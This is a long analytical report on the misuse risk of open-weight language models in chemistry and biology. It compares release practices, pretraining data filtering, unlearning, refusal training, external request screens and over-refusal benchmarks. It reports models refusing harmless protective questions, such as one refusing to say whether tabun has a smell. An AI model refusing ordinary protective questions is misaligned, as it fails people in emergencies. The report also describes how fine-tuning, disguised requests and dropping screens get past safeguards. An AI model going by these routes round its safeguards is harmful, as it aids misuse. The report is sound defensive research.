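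Defenders of marginal risk can reply that withholding one model changes little when equally capable ones are available. The gpt-oss case supports them, because Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing. An attacker without gpt-oss could have downloaded either one and lost little or no capability in biology. In the invented example, if a competitor publishes a model with the same score a month later, holding back the fourth model only delays access to that capability by a month.

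The argument that similar models are already available works well for a developer that is catching up. It is weaker when a model is more capable than any already released, because that model is the only source of the extra capability until another matches it. The argument also treats models with equal scores as equally risky, though Wallace and colleagues caution that such models may differ in how easy they are to run or alter and in how often they make things up. The larger gpt-oss model has about a sixth as many parameters as DeepSeek R1, so more people can run it, and a similar score may mean a somewhat greater risk.

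The dispute now matters in practice. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025. AISI estimated that open models generally trail closed ones by four to eight months. If the same lag applies in biology, some open models reached a similar level between November 2025 and March 2026. Nobody has shown that it does, and ChatGPT agent's abilities also depended on its tools. But if the estimate holds, a company that published a similar open model in the summer of 2026 could truthfully have reported almost no marginal risk, even though the model was above OpenAI's absolute threshold.

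A company may be right that its own restraint would achieve little, but the combined effect of all the releases may still be unacceptable. A limit on that combined effect would work only if most of the leading developers observed it.

Developers can also restrict a model's release or carry it out in stages. Tse and colleagues divide models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or gradual release and a red zone for suspension. Their example of gradual release is Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing dual-use risks, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then opened access more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Gradual release gives defenders time to prepare and lets the developer stop if something goes wrong.

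The zones have no numerical boundaries. Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh a model's capabilities, its likely attackers and the conditions of its use against society's ability to absorb the harm. Changes in that ability could justify different decisions about the same model at different times. This approach is sensible, but it leaves developers a great deal of discretion, and Z.ai, which helped write the guide, competes by publishing weights.

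### Where are the chemistry tests?

OpenAI's "Biological and Chemical" risk category covers both subjects, as did its Safety Advisory Group's conclusion about gpt-oss. But all five capability tests the model card lists in this category are biological, as are the four that SecureBio ran. Wallace and colleagues used some chemistry questions to prepare the worst-case version but published no chemistry score for it.

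OpenAI's documents on recent closed models show the same pattern. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), the category still covers both biology and chemistry, but the headings for the tests that decide whether a model is High or the level above it, "Critical", mention only biological capabilities. Another heading covers unspecified "informational assessments", which might include chemistry. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), about a model for life-science research, lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", on subjects such as viruses, proteins and laboratory procedures. It also covers medicinal chemistry, but among the tests of beneficial abilities.

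OpenAI may have chemistry results that it has not published, and it has an understandable reason to put biology first, because a disease, unlike a chemical release, can spread from person to person. But a reader who sees that gpt-oss fell below High in "Biological and Chemical Risk" could easily assume that OpenAI had measured both risks to the same standard.

The published results don't show whether the altered gpt-oss could find mistakes in a chemical procedure, or how it would compare with a professional chemist or other open models at chemistry. Its biology scores are a poor substitute for chemistry tests, because even within chemistry a model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, as Shanghai AI Lab's results showed.

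A chemistry version of ProtocolQA would be fairly easy to build. Chemists could insert errors into harmless procedures and ask both models and professionals to find them. As in biology, the test would measure a skill that matters for misuse without asking anyone to write about weapons.

### What other developers have published

Amazon has shown that a company can publish chemistry tests without revealing anything dangerous. It brought in the Gomes Group, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University who work with AI, to test the closed models described in *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025). The group ran automated tests on 39 hazardous chemicals, including controlled drugs and chemical warfare agents. It also tested whether models could assign 362 common chemicals the standard hazard ratings used on American warning signs. Two further exercises, done by hand, examined whether a person could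 assemble something dangerous from a series of separate requests.

Amazon added a test with pictures for Nova 2.0 Lite, a later closed model. According to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, the model had to recognise a chemical from a drawing of its structure, assess its hazards and decide whether to answer a question about it. The experts who wrote the questions supplied correct answers for the safe ones and refusal criteria for the dangerous ones, so the test can detect over-refusal as well as harmful help. Amazon reports that Nova 2.0 Lite handled dangerous questions more safely than the earlier Nova Premier did. This kind of test would be just as easy to run on an open-weight model, but altering the weights could remove the refusals it measures.

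*Gemini 2.5* (2025), also about closed models, describes how experts in biological, radiological and nuclear risks graded the models' answers to open-ended questions. Google said it did not run such assessments for chemical information at the time. This refers to Google's internal testing, and outside testers also examined the models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Google's open-weight Gemma models matter more for survival assistants because the two smallest models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* family can run completely offline on phones and Raspberry Pi computers. NVIDIA, which hosts the 31-billion-parameter version, says the training data was filtered for sensitive material and safety. Readers can infer little from such filtering about how much chemistry the model still knows.

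Z.ai's guide with Concordia AI takes its "red lines", outcomes that a developer should treat as unacceptable, from an earlier framework. The main text lists hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI, while chemical safety appears in a footnote. The guide's example of worst-case testing, OpenAI's work on biology and hacking, doesn't cover chemistry either.

Tse and colleagues cite the peer review of DeepSeek's R1 paper, and its publication in *Nature*, as good practice. They also cite the paper's warning that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get around a model's safeguards, and that fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further. But the paper came out in September 2025, nearly eight months after DeepSeek published the weights, so its reviewers could improve the public record but not affect the decision to release the model.

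Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 tests provide some outside evidence on chemistry for models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and Reflection AI's tests do the same for current open models. However, both sets of results are multiple-choice scores for unaltered models. The Swiss developers of Apertus came closer to a worst-case test in chemistry by examining altered versions of their model. They also checked its answers against the web to assess marginal risk.

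OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer general-purpose open-weight model than gpt-oss. In April 2026, its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share weights, still presented the larger gpt-oss as its most advanced open model. OpenAI's main releases between July and early November included no open-weight successor. Its other open-weight language models are specialised. TechInformed reported that the two gpt-oss-safeguard models check text against a safety policy the user supplies. A 2026 model called Privacy Filter finds personal details so that people can remove them, according to LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (2026).

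The August 2025 study is still the main public account of OpenAI's worst-case testing for open weights, but open models from other companies are now much more capable than the ones it used for comparison. Wallace and colleagues expected this progress and wrote that if it continued at a similar pace, even small open models might eventually reach the High capability level. They added that safe releases would then probably require new ways to stop people from tuning a model for harmful tasks.

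## Can hazardous knowledge be kept out of a model?

Leaving a subject out of a model's training text greatly reduces the model's knowledge of it, and later training meant to restore that knowledge recovers only part of it. But a model filtered this way can still use a hazardous document that someone gives it. The clearest results come from biology and fairly small models. Only one published study seems to have included chemistry, and it found a small effect. People who have worked on filtering disagree about how much useful science a stronger filter would remove.

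### Why remove knowledge instead of hiding it?

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in its weights, so anyone who removes the refusals can get that knowledge. Filtering removes hazardous text from the training data before the model learns from it. If none of the remaining text covers a subject, the model is unlikely to learn much about it. Anyone who wants the model to have the missing knowledge then has to train it further, which takes suitable text and computing time.

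Unlearning aims for the same result by training a model on everything, then training it again to erase one subject. In one method, circuit breaking, the extra training scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text and leaves the activity unchanged for harmless text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo the existing methods. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of text.) The paper quotes earlier research suggesting that this happens because fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a capability and leaves the capability intact.

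The team came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and studies open models. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, argues that a model ignorant of bomb-making would be little use to a bomber even if it answered every question. EleutherAI expects that enough good text would eventually teach a filtered model the missing subject, but hopes filtering will stop people who have little such text. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of degree, which researchers measure by how much further training a safeguard survives.

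Some large developers say they filter their training text, but they reveal little about it. In its model card for gpt-oss, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI says it filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that the big companies could easily afford to experiment with filtering, but "who knows if they do it". O'Brien and colleagues looked at several developers' public statements and found no precise details of what each company had removed, how much, by what method or with what effect.

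### How the *Deep Ignorance* filter works

The filter had to find text related to biological threats among more than 400 million documents. Running a large language model over all of them would have taken a great deal of computation, so a check that needed much less handled most documents and a more careful one handled the rest.

The check that takes little computing power searches each document for about 6,000 words and phrases. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compiled the list from 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of the WMDP benchmark had collected as examples of knowledge related to biological threats. A document with fewer than two of the listed terms stays in the training text, and more than 90% of documents pass this check.

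A classifier, a small model that sorts text instead of writing it, then estimates the probability that each remaining document belongs with threat-related papers. The team trained it on 198,184 examples, which included threat-related papers, ordinary biology papers and general text. The filter removes any document that scores above a set threshold. For example, a news report about a flu outbreak might contain two listed words but could still score below the threshold because it explains nothing technical.

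Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors, so a company that can afford to train a model can afford to filter its training text this way.

The team didn't use both checks throughout training. The main stage covered 500 billion tokens, and the final stage covered 50 billion and contained more scientific and instructional text. The table shows how the two filtered versions differed.

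| Version | Main stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | Word list alone, removing 8.42% of documents | Word list alone, removing 9.36% |
| Weak filter | Word list alone, removing 8.42% | Word list and classifier, removing 4.96% |

In the final stage, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the word list had flagged. If the proportion was similar in the main stage, almost half of what both versions discarded there was harmless. The team accepted this because they were more worried about missing hazardous text than about losing harmless biology text.

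### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models trained on filtered and unfiltered data had the same design and processed the same amount of text, so any difference between them came from what the filter removed. Few public studies train models from scratch, because pretraining is expensive.

They measured knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, but first they had to repair the test. Someone who always picked the longest of the four options would score 46%, far above chance. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer without seeing the question itself, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model assesses each answer separately and never sees the options side by side. (The chemistry part of WMDP may contain similar shortcuts, which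 is another reason to be wary of the raw scores that Shanghai AI Lab and others have published.)

The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version and close to chance on the repaired multiple-choice test. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, everyday physical reasoning, reading and common sense barely fell, although EleutherAI reports a slight drop in general knowledge with the strong filter.

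The team used high-school and college questions to check that harmless biology knowledge had survived, but left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap too much with the threat-related questions. These are the legitimate subjects the filter was most likely to damage, so although the measured damage was small, the results don't show whether a filtered model would still be useful to a virology student or an infectious-disease doctor. In chemistry, the legitimate subject closest to the hazardous material would be toxicology, which anyone treating a poisoning needs.

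The next table compares filtering with circuit breaking in four situations.

| Situation | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | Near chance | About equally ignorant |
| After hostile training on threat-related papers | Better, but still below the unfiltered model | Back to the unfiltered level after a little training |
| After harmless training on encyclopedia articles | No change | Safeguard quickly fails |
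| With a passage containing the answer | Nearly as good as the unfiltered model | Mostly fails to use the passage |

The hostile training lasted 10,000 steps and used about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. One person would need a long time to collect that much specialist text. But it is only about 0.06% of each model's original training text, so a well-funded group could train on much more.

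Training on harmless data may matter more to ordinary users, who could undo circuit breaking by accident, whereas a filtered model has no hidden knowledge for them to restore.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the threat-related papers with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in the other, and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This did not convincingly improve on the filter's protection, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit the test's remaining weaknesses. A model trained on deliberate errors about toxic substances could also hurt people who ask about them for innocent reasons, such as in an emergency.

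These results come from models that were weak even for their size. The team stopped increasing the amount of training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the original biology questions, and spent the rest of its computing budget on other experiments. One reader objected to O'Brien that a model that knows enough general science could reconstruct a removed subject from first principles, and that the only sure way to prevent this would be to remove the general science too. The 6.9-billion-parameter models showed no sign of doing so on the tests, but they reasoned poorly compared with current models, and a stronger model might work out some of the missing knowledge.

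The small size of the models the team tested is less of a drawback for survival assistants, because two of the paid devices run models of almost exactly that size, with 7 billion parameters. The results are a much weaker guide to the largest open models, which have hundreds of times as many parameters.

### A filtered model can still read

Filtering training data limits what a model learns, but a model with a library or a web connection can still look up the missing information. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of threat-related papers. The filtered models did little better than chance when given only the questions, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when also given the relevant summaries.

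This was an easy form of retrieval, because the team always supplied the right passage. A real assistant must search thousands of passages, and may find nothing or several that contradict each other. Even so, the result means that the maker of an offline survival assistant can't judge its safety by the model alone, because the assistant also draws on a stored library that its owner can usually add to.

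The same ability could restore some of the useful information that a filter removes. If a chemistry filter removed many pages about toxic gases, including pages about treating people who had breathed them, the maker could put official first-aid guidance in the library for the model to use. EleutherAI suggests a similar arrangement for closed models, in which a company gives only vetted users access to a database of dual-use material.

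In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played down the danger of people giving a model hazardous text. They made a familiar argument from the debate about uplift, that anyone who can find a hazardous document can read it without a model, so the model adds little. O'Brien (2026) no longer finds this convincing. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a page of short posts, he writes that the argument relied too much on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025. He now gets "tremendous uplift" from models in programming, which he already knew how to do.

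Programming is a favourable case because a model can test its code immediately by running it, whereas nobody can test a chemical procedure on a laptop. But O'Brien's correction seems right in principle, because finding a document doesn't guarantee being able to apply it.

A model with both circuit breaking and filtering resisted more of the team's tests than a model with only one of them, because circuit breaking interferes with a model's use of supplied text and filtering protects against later training. No combination resisted every test. O'Brien now thinks his paper may have painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering, and that open models need a safeguard that also stops them reasoning about hazardous text they are given. He says nobody yet knows how to build one that lasts.

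### Would it work for chemistry?

Anthropic ran the only published experiment that seems to include chemistry. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a single target. They used a classifier to score every pretraining document, removed those that scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. For comparison, they trained another model on the same number of unfiltered documents.

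The team compared several ways of spotting harmful documents, from simple lists of names to a large language model with written instructions. The large model did best on a set of artificial test documents, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that were harmful. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and needed little enough computing power to scan the whole collection.

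The ranking didn't hold in real training. Using the large model to double-check the small one's decisions gave a filter that didn't reduce harmful knowledge, and the score rose slightly. Chen and colleagues think that real web pages may differ too much from the artificial documents. A developer who checks a filter only on sample documents could therefore wrongly believe that it works, so the reliable check is to train a model and test what it knows.

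With the small classifier alone, the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of only 2.9 points. Chance is 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the one-third reduction Anthropic emphasises. After a correction for guessing, the unfiltered model answered about 12% of the questions correctly and the filtered one about 8%.

Neither figure is much evidence about a current model, because the unfiltered model scored so poorly. With the same correction, the best open model in Shanghai AI Lab's tests scored about 72% on the chemistry questions. Chen and colleagues also reported only one score for all subjects combined, so most of the reduction could have come from biology. They did not test whether later training would restore the knowledge, but they recommended testing it.

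In the study, the filtered model showed no significant loss on ordinary chemistry and biology questions at the threshold the team chose. When the team made the filter more aggressive, performance fell most in those two subjects.

In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on the social network X why the company had decided against relying on filtering to keep knowledge of chemical and biological weapons out of its models. Wei accepted the main advantage of filtering, that a model can't be tricked into sharing knowledge it doesn't have. But removing only text directly about weapons had fairly small effects on what models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and Wei thought making it work would probably require removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry. Wei wasn't sure the reduction in risk would be worth the loss to science.

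Wei also objected that models increasingly do their own research. A model that can search for a missing fact and reason about it depends less on having learned that fact in training. Anthropic instead screens the questions and answers that pass through its service.

O'Brien replied that Anthropic had not published the experiments, so nobody outside could judge them. He asked how careful the filtering was, how much neighbouring knowledge was lost along with the dangerous kind, and whether the company had tested broad filtering directly or extrapolated from simpler experiments. He seemed to think it especially important that, in his own work, replacing the removed documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. Wei didn't mention whether Anthropic had tried anything similar.

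He also pointed out that Anthropic has other defences because its models are closed. A safeguard that Anthropic can reasonably do without may be one of the few available to a developer who releases open models.

This removes much of the apparent conflict. Wei was explaining a decision about closed models that scientists use, and he may well be right about those. The two still disagree about how far anyone can separate hazardous chemistry from useful chemistry, and neither has published evidence on that question. *Deep Ignorance* achieved its near-chance scores in biology by discarding more than 8% of all documents, many of them harmless. Anthropic's published study had a narrower target and a smaller effect, as one would expect from Wei's account.

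Hazardous chemistry will probably be difficult to filter out. A word list can't distinguish chlorine used as a weapon from chlorine used as a disinfectant, so filtering would have to rely more on the classifier. Many of the principles behind toxic products also apply to medicines and pesticides. A model trained without pages about particular compounds could still learn those principles, and removing the principles as well would make it poor at chemistry.

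How much that matters depends on the product. An offline survival assistant needs to know about burns, contaminated water and carbon monoxide, but rarely needs advanced chemistry. O'Brien quotes the British MP Sarah Edwards, who asked at a parliamentary hearing with AISI in October 2026 why models for specific public-sector tasks had to learn from "everything in the world". The same question applies to a first-aid tool. O'Brien suggests that developers could make two versions of a model, a filtered one for nearly everyone and a fuller one for registered specialists such as biologists. An open developer could publish the first and keep the second on its own servers.

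The makers of survival assistants can't keep hazardous knowledge out of a model themselves, because they mostly package standard models from companies such as Google, IBM and Alibaba. They would need one of those companies to offer a version with less chemistry knowledge but intact safety knowledge.

OpenAI tried a milder measure on gpt-oss, halving some of the biology data in its training, and saw no clear effect. This is limited evidence against filtering, because training text repeats most well-known facts many times, and half the documents can still contain nearly all of them. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, tried to remove every relevant document. Still, the worst-case version of gpt-oss, with the help of web access, did well on written biology questions despite OpenAI's filtering. O'Brien has acknowledged that OpenAI's negative results are hard to reconcile with the positive ones.

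### Making knowledge harder to relearn

A filtered model has no knowledge of the missing subject, but it can learn the subject quickly once someone supplies the text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), released in November by two researchers at EPFL in Lausanne, tested a way to slow that learning.

The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and biology as a related subject that the model should still know. A classifier ranked the training documents by medical content, and they removed the top 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that lowered the probability of the correct next token, which ordinary training raises.

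Other researchers had found that applying this kind of reversed training to a finished model tends to damage its general abilities. Spreading it through pretraining did much less harm, perhaps because the ordinary training steps in between repaired the damage.

Glarou and Jaggi measured each model's resistance to relearning by training it on medical papers until it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows how much text this took for their largest models, which had about 1 billion parameters. The other columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered model at answering questions before relearning.

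| Method | Text needed to relearn | Loss in medicine | Loss in biology | Loss in general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Masking individual medical words | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during pretraining (DETER) | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

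DETER required just over 20 times as much text as removing documents alone. It damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than masking words or unlearning did, but more than removing documents alone.

The row for unlearning shows that this model appeared to have the least medical knowledge when the researchers first tested it, yet it relearned medicine almost as fast as the model that had only been filtered. A developer who reported only the first result would give a false impression of safety, because a model's lack of knowledge at release is a poor guide to how long that lack will last.

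DETER's advantage grew with model size. The smallest model, with 113 million parameters, needed about three times as much text as its filtered counterpart, and the next two sizes needed about 4 and 13.5 times as much. If the trend continued, the method would suit large models well, but the largest model Glarou and Jaggi tested was a typical size for one that runs on a phone.

The absolute amounts are small. About 2 million tokens is some 1.6 million words, or 16 long books, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 300 million tokens of further training to some extent. The two studies used different endpoints, however. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical papers well, which depends partly on learning their vocabulary and style, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the training for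 longer, the DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered one, but by the end it did no worse than the model with masked words. The figure of 20 therefore suggests that the method is promising, but it doesn't show a twentyfold increase in safety.

DETER also does not address documents supplied to a model, because it tests only what the model has learned. Medicine is an easier target than hazardous chemistry in one respect, because there is plenty of medical text to train a classifier and run the reversed steps.

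AISI has studied how well filtering lasts in a different kind of model, the protein language model. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and biologists use them to predict how proteins behave. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The filtered models became worse at predictions about viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect people, but largely kept their ability with other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models.

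Knowledge filtered out of a model can sometimes be restored with modest resources. Maiwald and colleagues found this, and a separate collaboration that included the AI company Scale also reported it for open biological models.

Protein models don't read or write ordinary text, so the finding doesn't apply directly to chatbots. It does weaken one argument for publishing weights. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify open release. Filtering alone doesn't justify it when someone with relevant data can cheaply reverse the filtering.

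### Filtering a very large model

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters, is the largest open model whose developer has described such filtering. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported in October that Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the text and practice tasks it used to develop the model, and tried to keep general programming skills. The company published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

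The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still did better than the company's previous model, so filtering removed only some of the hacking ability that general progress had added. AISI later found the published model about as good at hacking as the closed Claude Mythos 5.

Moonshot had aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It may have met that goal if closed models could already do as much. This is the marginal-risk argument again, with the best closed model as the baseline.

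This may not have been pretraining filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Unless Moonshot had already filtered K3's pretraining text, it removed material only from the later stages of training, and the new model started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking, which would make the modest result unsurprising.

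In hacking, as in chemistry, harmful and useful skills overlap. Finding a flaw in a program takes skills close to those needed to write or repair one, so a developer can't remove much of a model's hacking ability without harming its programming ability. O'Brien considers Moonshot's reduction weak and worries that companies will present filtering as a complete solution. He expects aggressive filtering to help for a while, then to lose its effect as models become better at using whatever text they find.

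## What can refusals, screening and product design still do once a model is public?

Safeguards on a downloaded model mainly affect people who aren't trying to defeat them. Refusal training stops the model from answering most outright requests for something dangerous, and a separate chemistry screen blocked every risky request in its developers' own test. But whoever runs the model can run it without either safeguard. Both also block some harmless questions, which could be serious in an emergency.

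### What refusal training still achieves

Anyone with a model's weights and some technical skill can undo its refusal training, but many users have no reason to. A survival assistant built on the model keeps the developer's refusals unless its maker changes something, so a small firm with no safety staff starts with refusals it didn't have to design.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this default depends on the way people ask. The team, from the company Scale AI and South Korea's AI safety institute, used 1,235 harmful requests about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive military information. It took 739 of them from an earlier Scale AI test and wrote the rest. Each request had a version that disguised its purpose and a plain version of a sentence or two. Fourteen models complied with an average of 9.6% of the plain requests. Open models refused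 only 23.2% of the disguised requests in English, while closed models refused 61.2%.

Refusal training in an open model is therefore much better at stopping an angry or curious person who types the first thing that comes to mind than someone who prepares. It can also prevent accidents. Someone trying to make a cleaning product stronger may not know that the mixture would give off a toxic gas, and a refusal that explains the danger protects them. But these figures don't measure how many people give up after a refusal and how many look elsewhere.

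Some open models offer very little of this protection in chemistry. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, asked 11 models how to make 282 compounds. Fifty were harmless, and the rest were poisons, explosives, chemical weapons, controlled drugs or substances banned in sport. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost none of the requests. Its answers may not have been much use in a laboratory, because no model in the study was significantly better than chance at choosing between two catalysts for a reaction. Still, a product built on a model like this would refuse almost none of these requests unless its maker added a safeguard.

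### A screen outside the model

A screen is a separate program that checks a request before the model or any connected equipment acts on it. Shao and colleagues, who ran the audit of 22 models, designed a screen called ChemGuard-MS, mainly for models that can operate chemistry software and laboratory equipment. It assesses the substance and the requested action separately.

The system looks up the compound in official records, compares its structure and physical properties with those of listed compounds, and predicts whether it would act on any of 12 human proteins. Any of this evidence can lead the system to flag the compound.

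To assess the action, a small Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters sorts the request into one of the four classes: descriptive, protective, transformative or acquisition. It does so for two wordings of the same request, so that a mistake about one wording doesn't decide the outcome alone. A fixed rule then combines the results:

- If both wordings count as descriptive or protective, the system allows the request, whatever the compound.
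- If either wording counts as making or obtaining something and the compound has a flag, the system blocks the request.
- If the compound has no flag but information about it is incomplete, or the two wordings got conflicting labels, the system holds the request for review.
- Otherwise, the system allows the request.

Under this rule, a lifeguard can ask what chlorine does to the lungs even if the system has flagged chlorine.

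Shao and colleagues tested the system on 82 compounds that American law had controlled since 2016 and 410 reference compounds, inserting each into 64 request templates. The system blocked 93.9% of requests to make or obtain the controlled compounds and held the rest. It allowed 98.3% of descriptive and protective requests, including every protective one. However, it blocked or held 25.1% of requests to make or obtain reference compounds. The table applies these rates to 1,000 requests of each kind.

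| Request | Allowed | Held | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make or obtain a risk-group compound | 0 | 61 | 939 |
| Make or obtain a reference compound | 749 | 210 | 41 |
| Descriptive or protective, any compound | 983 | 14 | 3 |

Real users won't send equal numbers of each kind. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 requests to a survival assistant include 900 descriptive or protective ones, 95 about making or obtaining ordinary substances and 5 about making or obtaining dangerous ones. The screen would stop all 5 dangerous requests, but also about 24 of the 95 ordinary ones and 15 of the 900. Nearly nine in ten of the requests it stopped would be harmless.

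Holding a request for review causes only a minor delay in a laboratory, where a colleague can check it, but amounts to refusing it in a cabin with no connection, where nobody can. The maker of an offline product could instead show a warning and then allow held requests. This would let through 210 more of every 1,000 ordinary requests to make or obtain something, but it would also let through 61 of every 1,000 risky ones.

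The 93.9% figure effectively comes from a sample of 82 compounds, not 2,624 risky requests, because the system blocked every request about 77 of the compounds and held every request about the other five. A standard 95% confidence interval for 77 out of 82 runs from about 87% to 97%. The compounds were also newly controlled substances, which are mostly drugs, so the result is little evidence of how the system would handle requests about toxic gases or explosives.

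Official lists contributed to the flags for 59 of the 77 blocked compounds, and the system flagged the other 18 from its calculations alone. Those calculations are less dependable for unfamiliar chemistry. In a historical test, Shao and colleagues used only the records that existed before each compound came under control. Comparing structures and properties caught 57 of the 58 compounds whose core structure was already on the lists, but only 33 of the 49 with a new one. Adding the predictions about human proteins, the most elaborate part of the molecular check, didn't improve the total.

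The test of actions was easier than real use. Shao and colleagues had examined the templates' wording while developing the system, although none exactly matched the training text. The requests also included the compound's name and structure, but a survival assistant's user might mention only "the stuff in the green bottle". The screen controlled only simulated tools.

General-purpose filters did much worse in a smaller experiment. Shao and colleagues tested three (Llama Guard, GPT-OSS Safeguard and Nemotron Content Safety) on 13 risk-group compounds and 13 harmless controls, rewording the requests in various ways.

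| Filter | Let through, risk-group compounds | Let through, harmless controls |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 74.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 90.9% | 92.8% |
| Nemotron Content Safety | 99.0% | 99.0% |

None of the filters separated the two groups usefully, and Llama Guard stopped more of the harmless requests than the risky ones. The rewording was meant to make the test hard, and 26 compounds is a small sample, but a company that adds one of these filters to its product shouldn't assume that the filter can tell risky chemistry requests from harmless ones.

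Unlike refusal training, an outside screen isn't affected by changes to the model's weights. But it works only if whoever runs the model chooses to keep it, and running a downloaded model without a screen takes no skill, while removing refusals takes some. A screen therefore suits a school server, a laboratory or a hosted service, where one person decides what everyone else can use. It does little to stop someone who downloads the model to misuse it.

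### When a refusal does harm

A parent whose child has swallowed something, a tenant who smells fumes, or someone who wants to know which products to store apart may name a dangerous chemical in the first sentence. A model that refuses because of the name fails them when they most need an answer, and an offline user can't simply try another chatbot.

Models sometimes refuse questions whose answers would help protect people. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models whether various compounds have a smell. The closed model Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer for tabun, a nerve agent, although people who design protective equipment or assess an exposure need this information. The earlier Claude Opus 4.5 answered, as did the models from other companies, including DeepSeek and Llama.

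To measure over-refusal fairly, researchers pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has 500 such pairs, 180 of them about CBRNE. For each harmful request, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contained particular dangerous content, and three language models voted on each question. A model's risk score is the average percentage of "yes" votes, so 0 is best and 100 is worst. Its over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless requests it refused. The table gives the CBRNE results for open-weight models.

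| Open-weight model | Risk score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.2 | 0 of 180 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.8 | 2 of 180 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 61.8 | 3 of 180 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.4 | 1 of 180 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.3 | 8 of 180 |

The safest of these models refused the most harmless requests, and the riskiest refused none. Closed models showed a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score across all subjects, 14.1, but refused 21.8% of the harmless requests. The trade-off between safety and helpfulness isn't fixed, though. Llama 3.1 70B had a lower risk score than Mixtral and refused fewer harmless requests, so better training can improve both.

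These models are old, and newer open ones seem much harder to misuse through ordinary conversation. On Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds private questions to the public ones, Kimi K3.1 Pro has a risk score of 18.7, compared with 74.4 for DeepSeek R1 and 13.4 for the closed GPT-6.2 Astra. But the leaderboard doesn't list over-refusal scores for the newer models, so readers can't tell whether they became safer partly by refusing more harmless requests.

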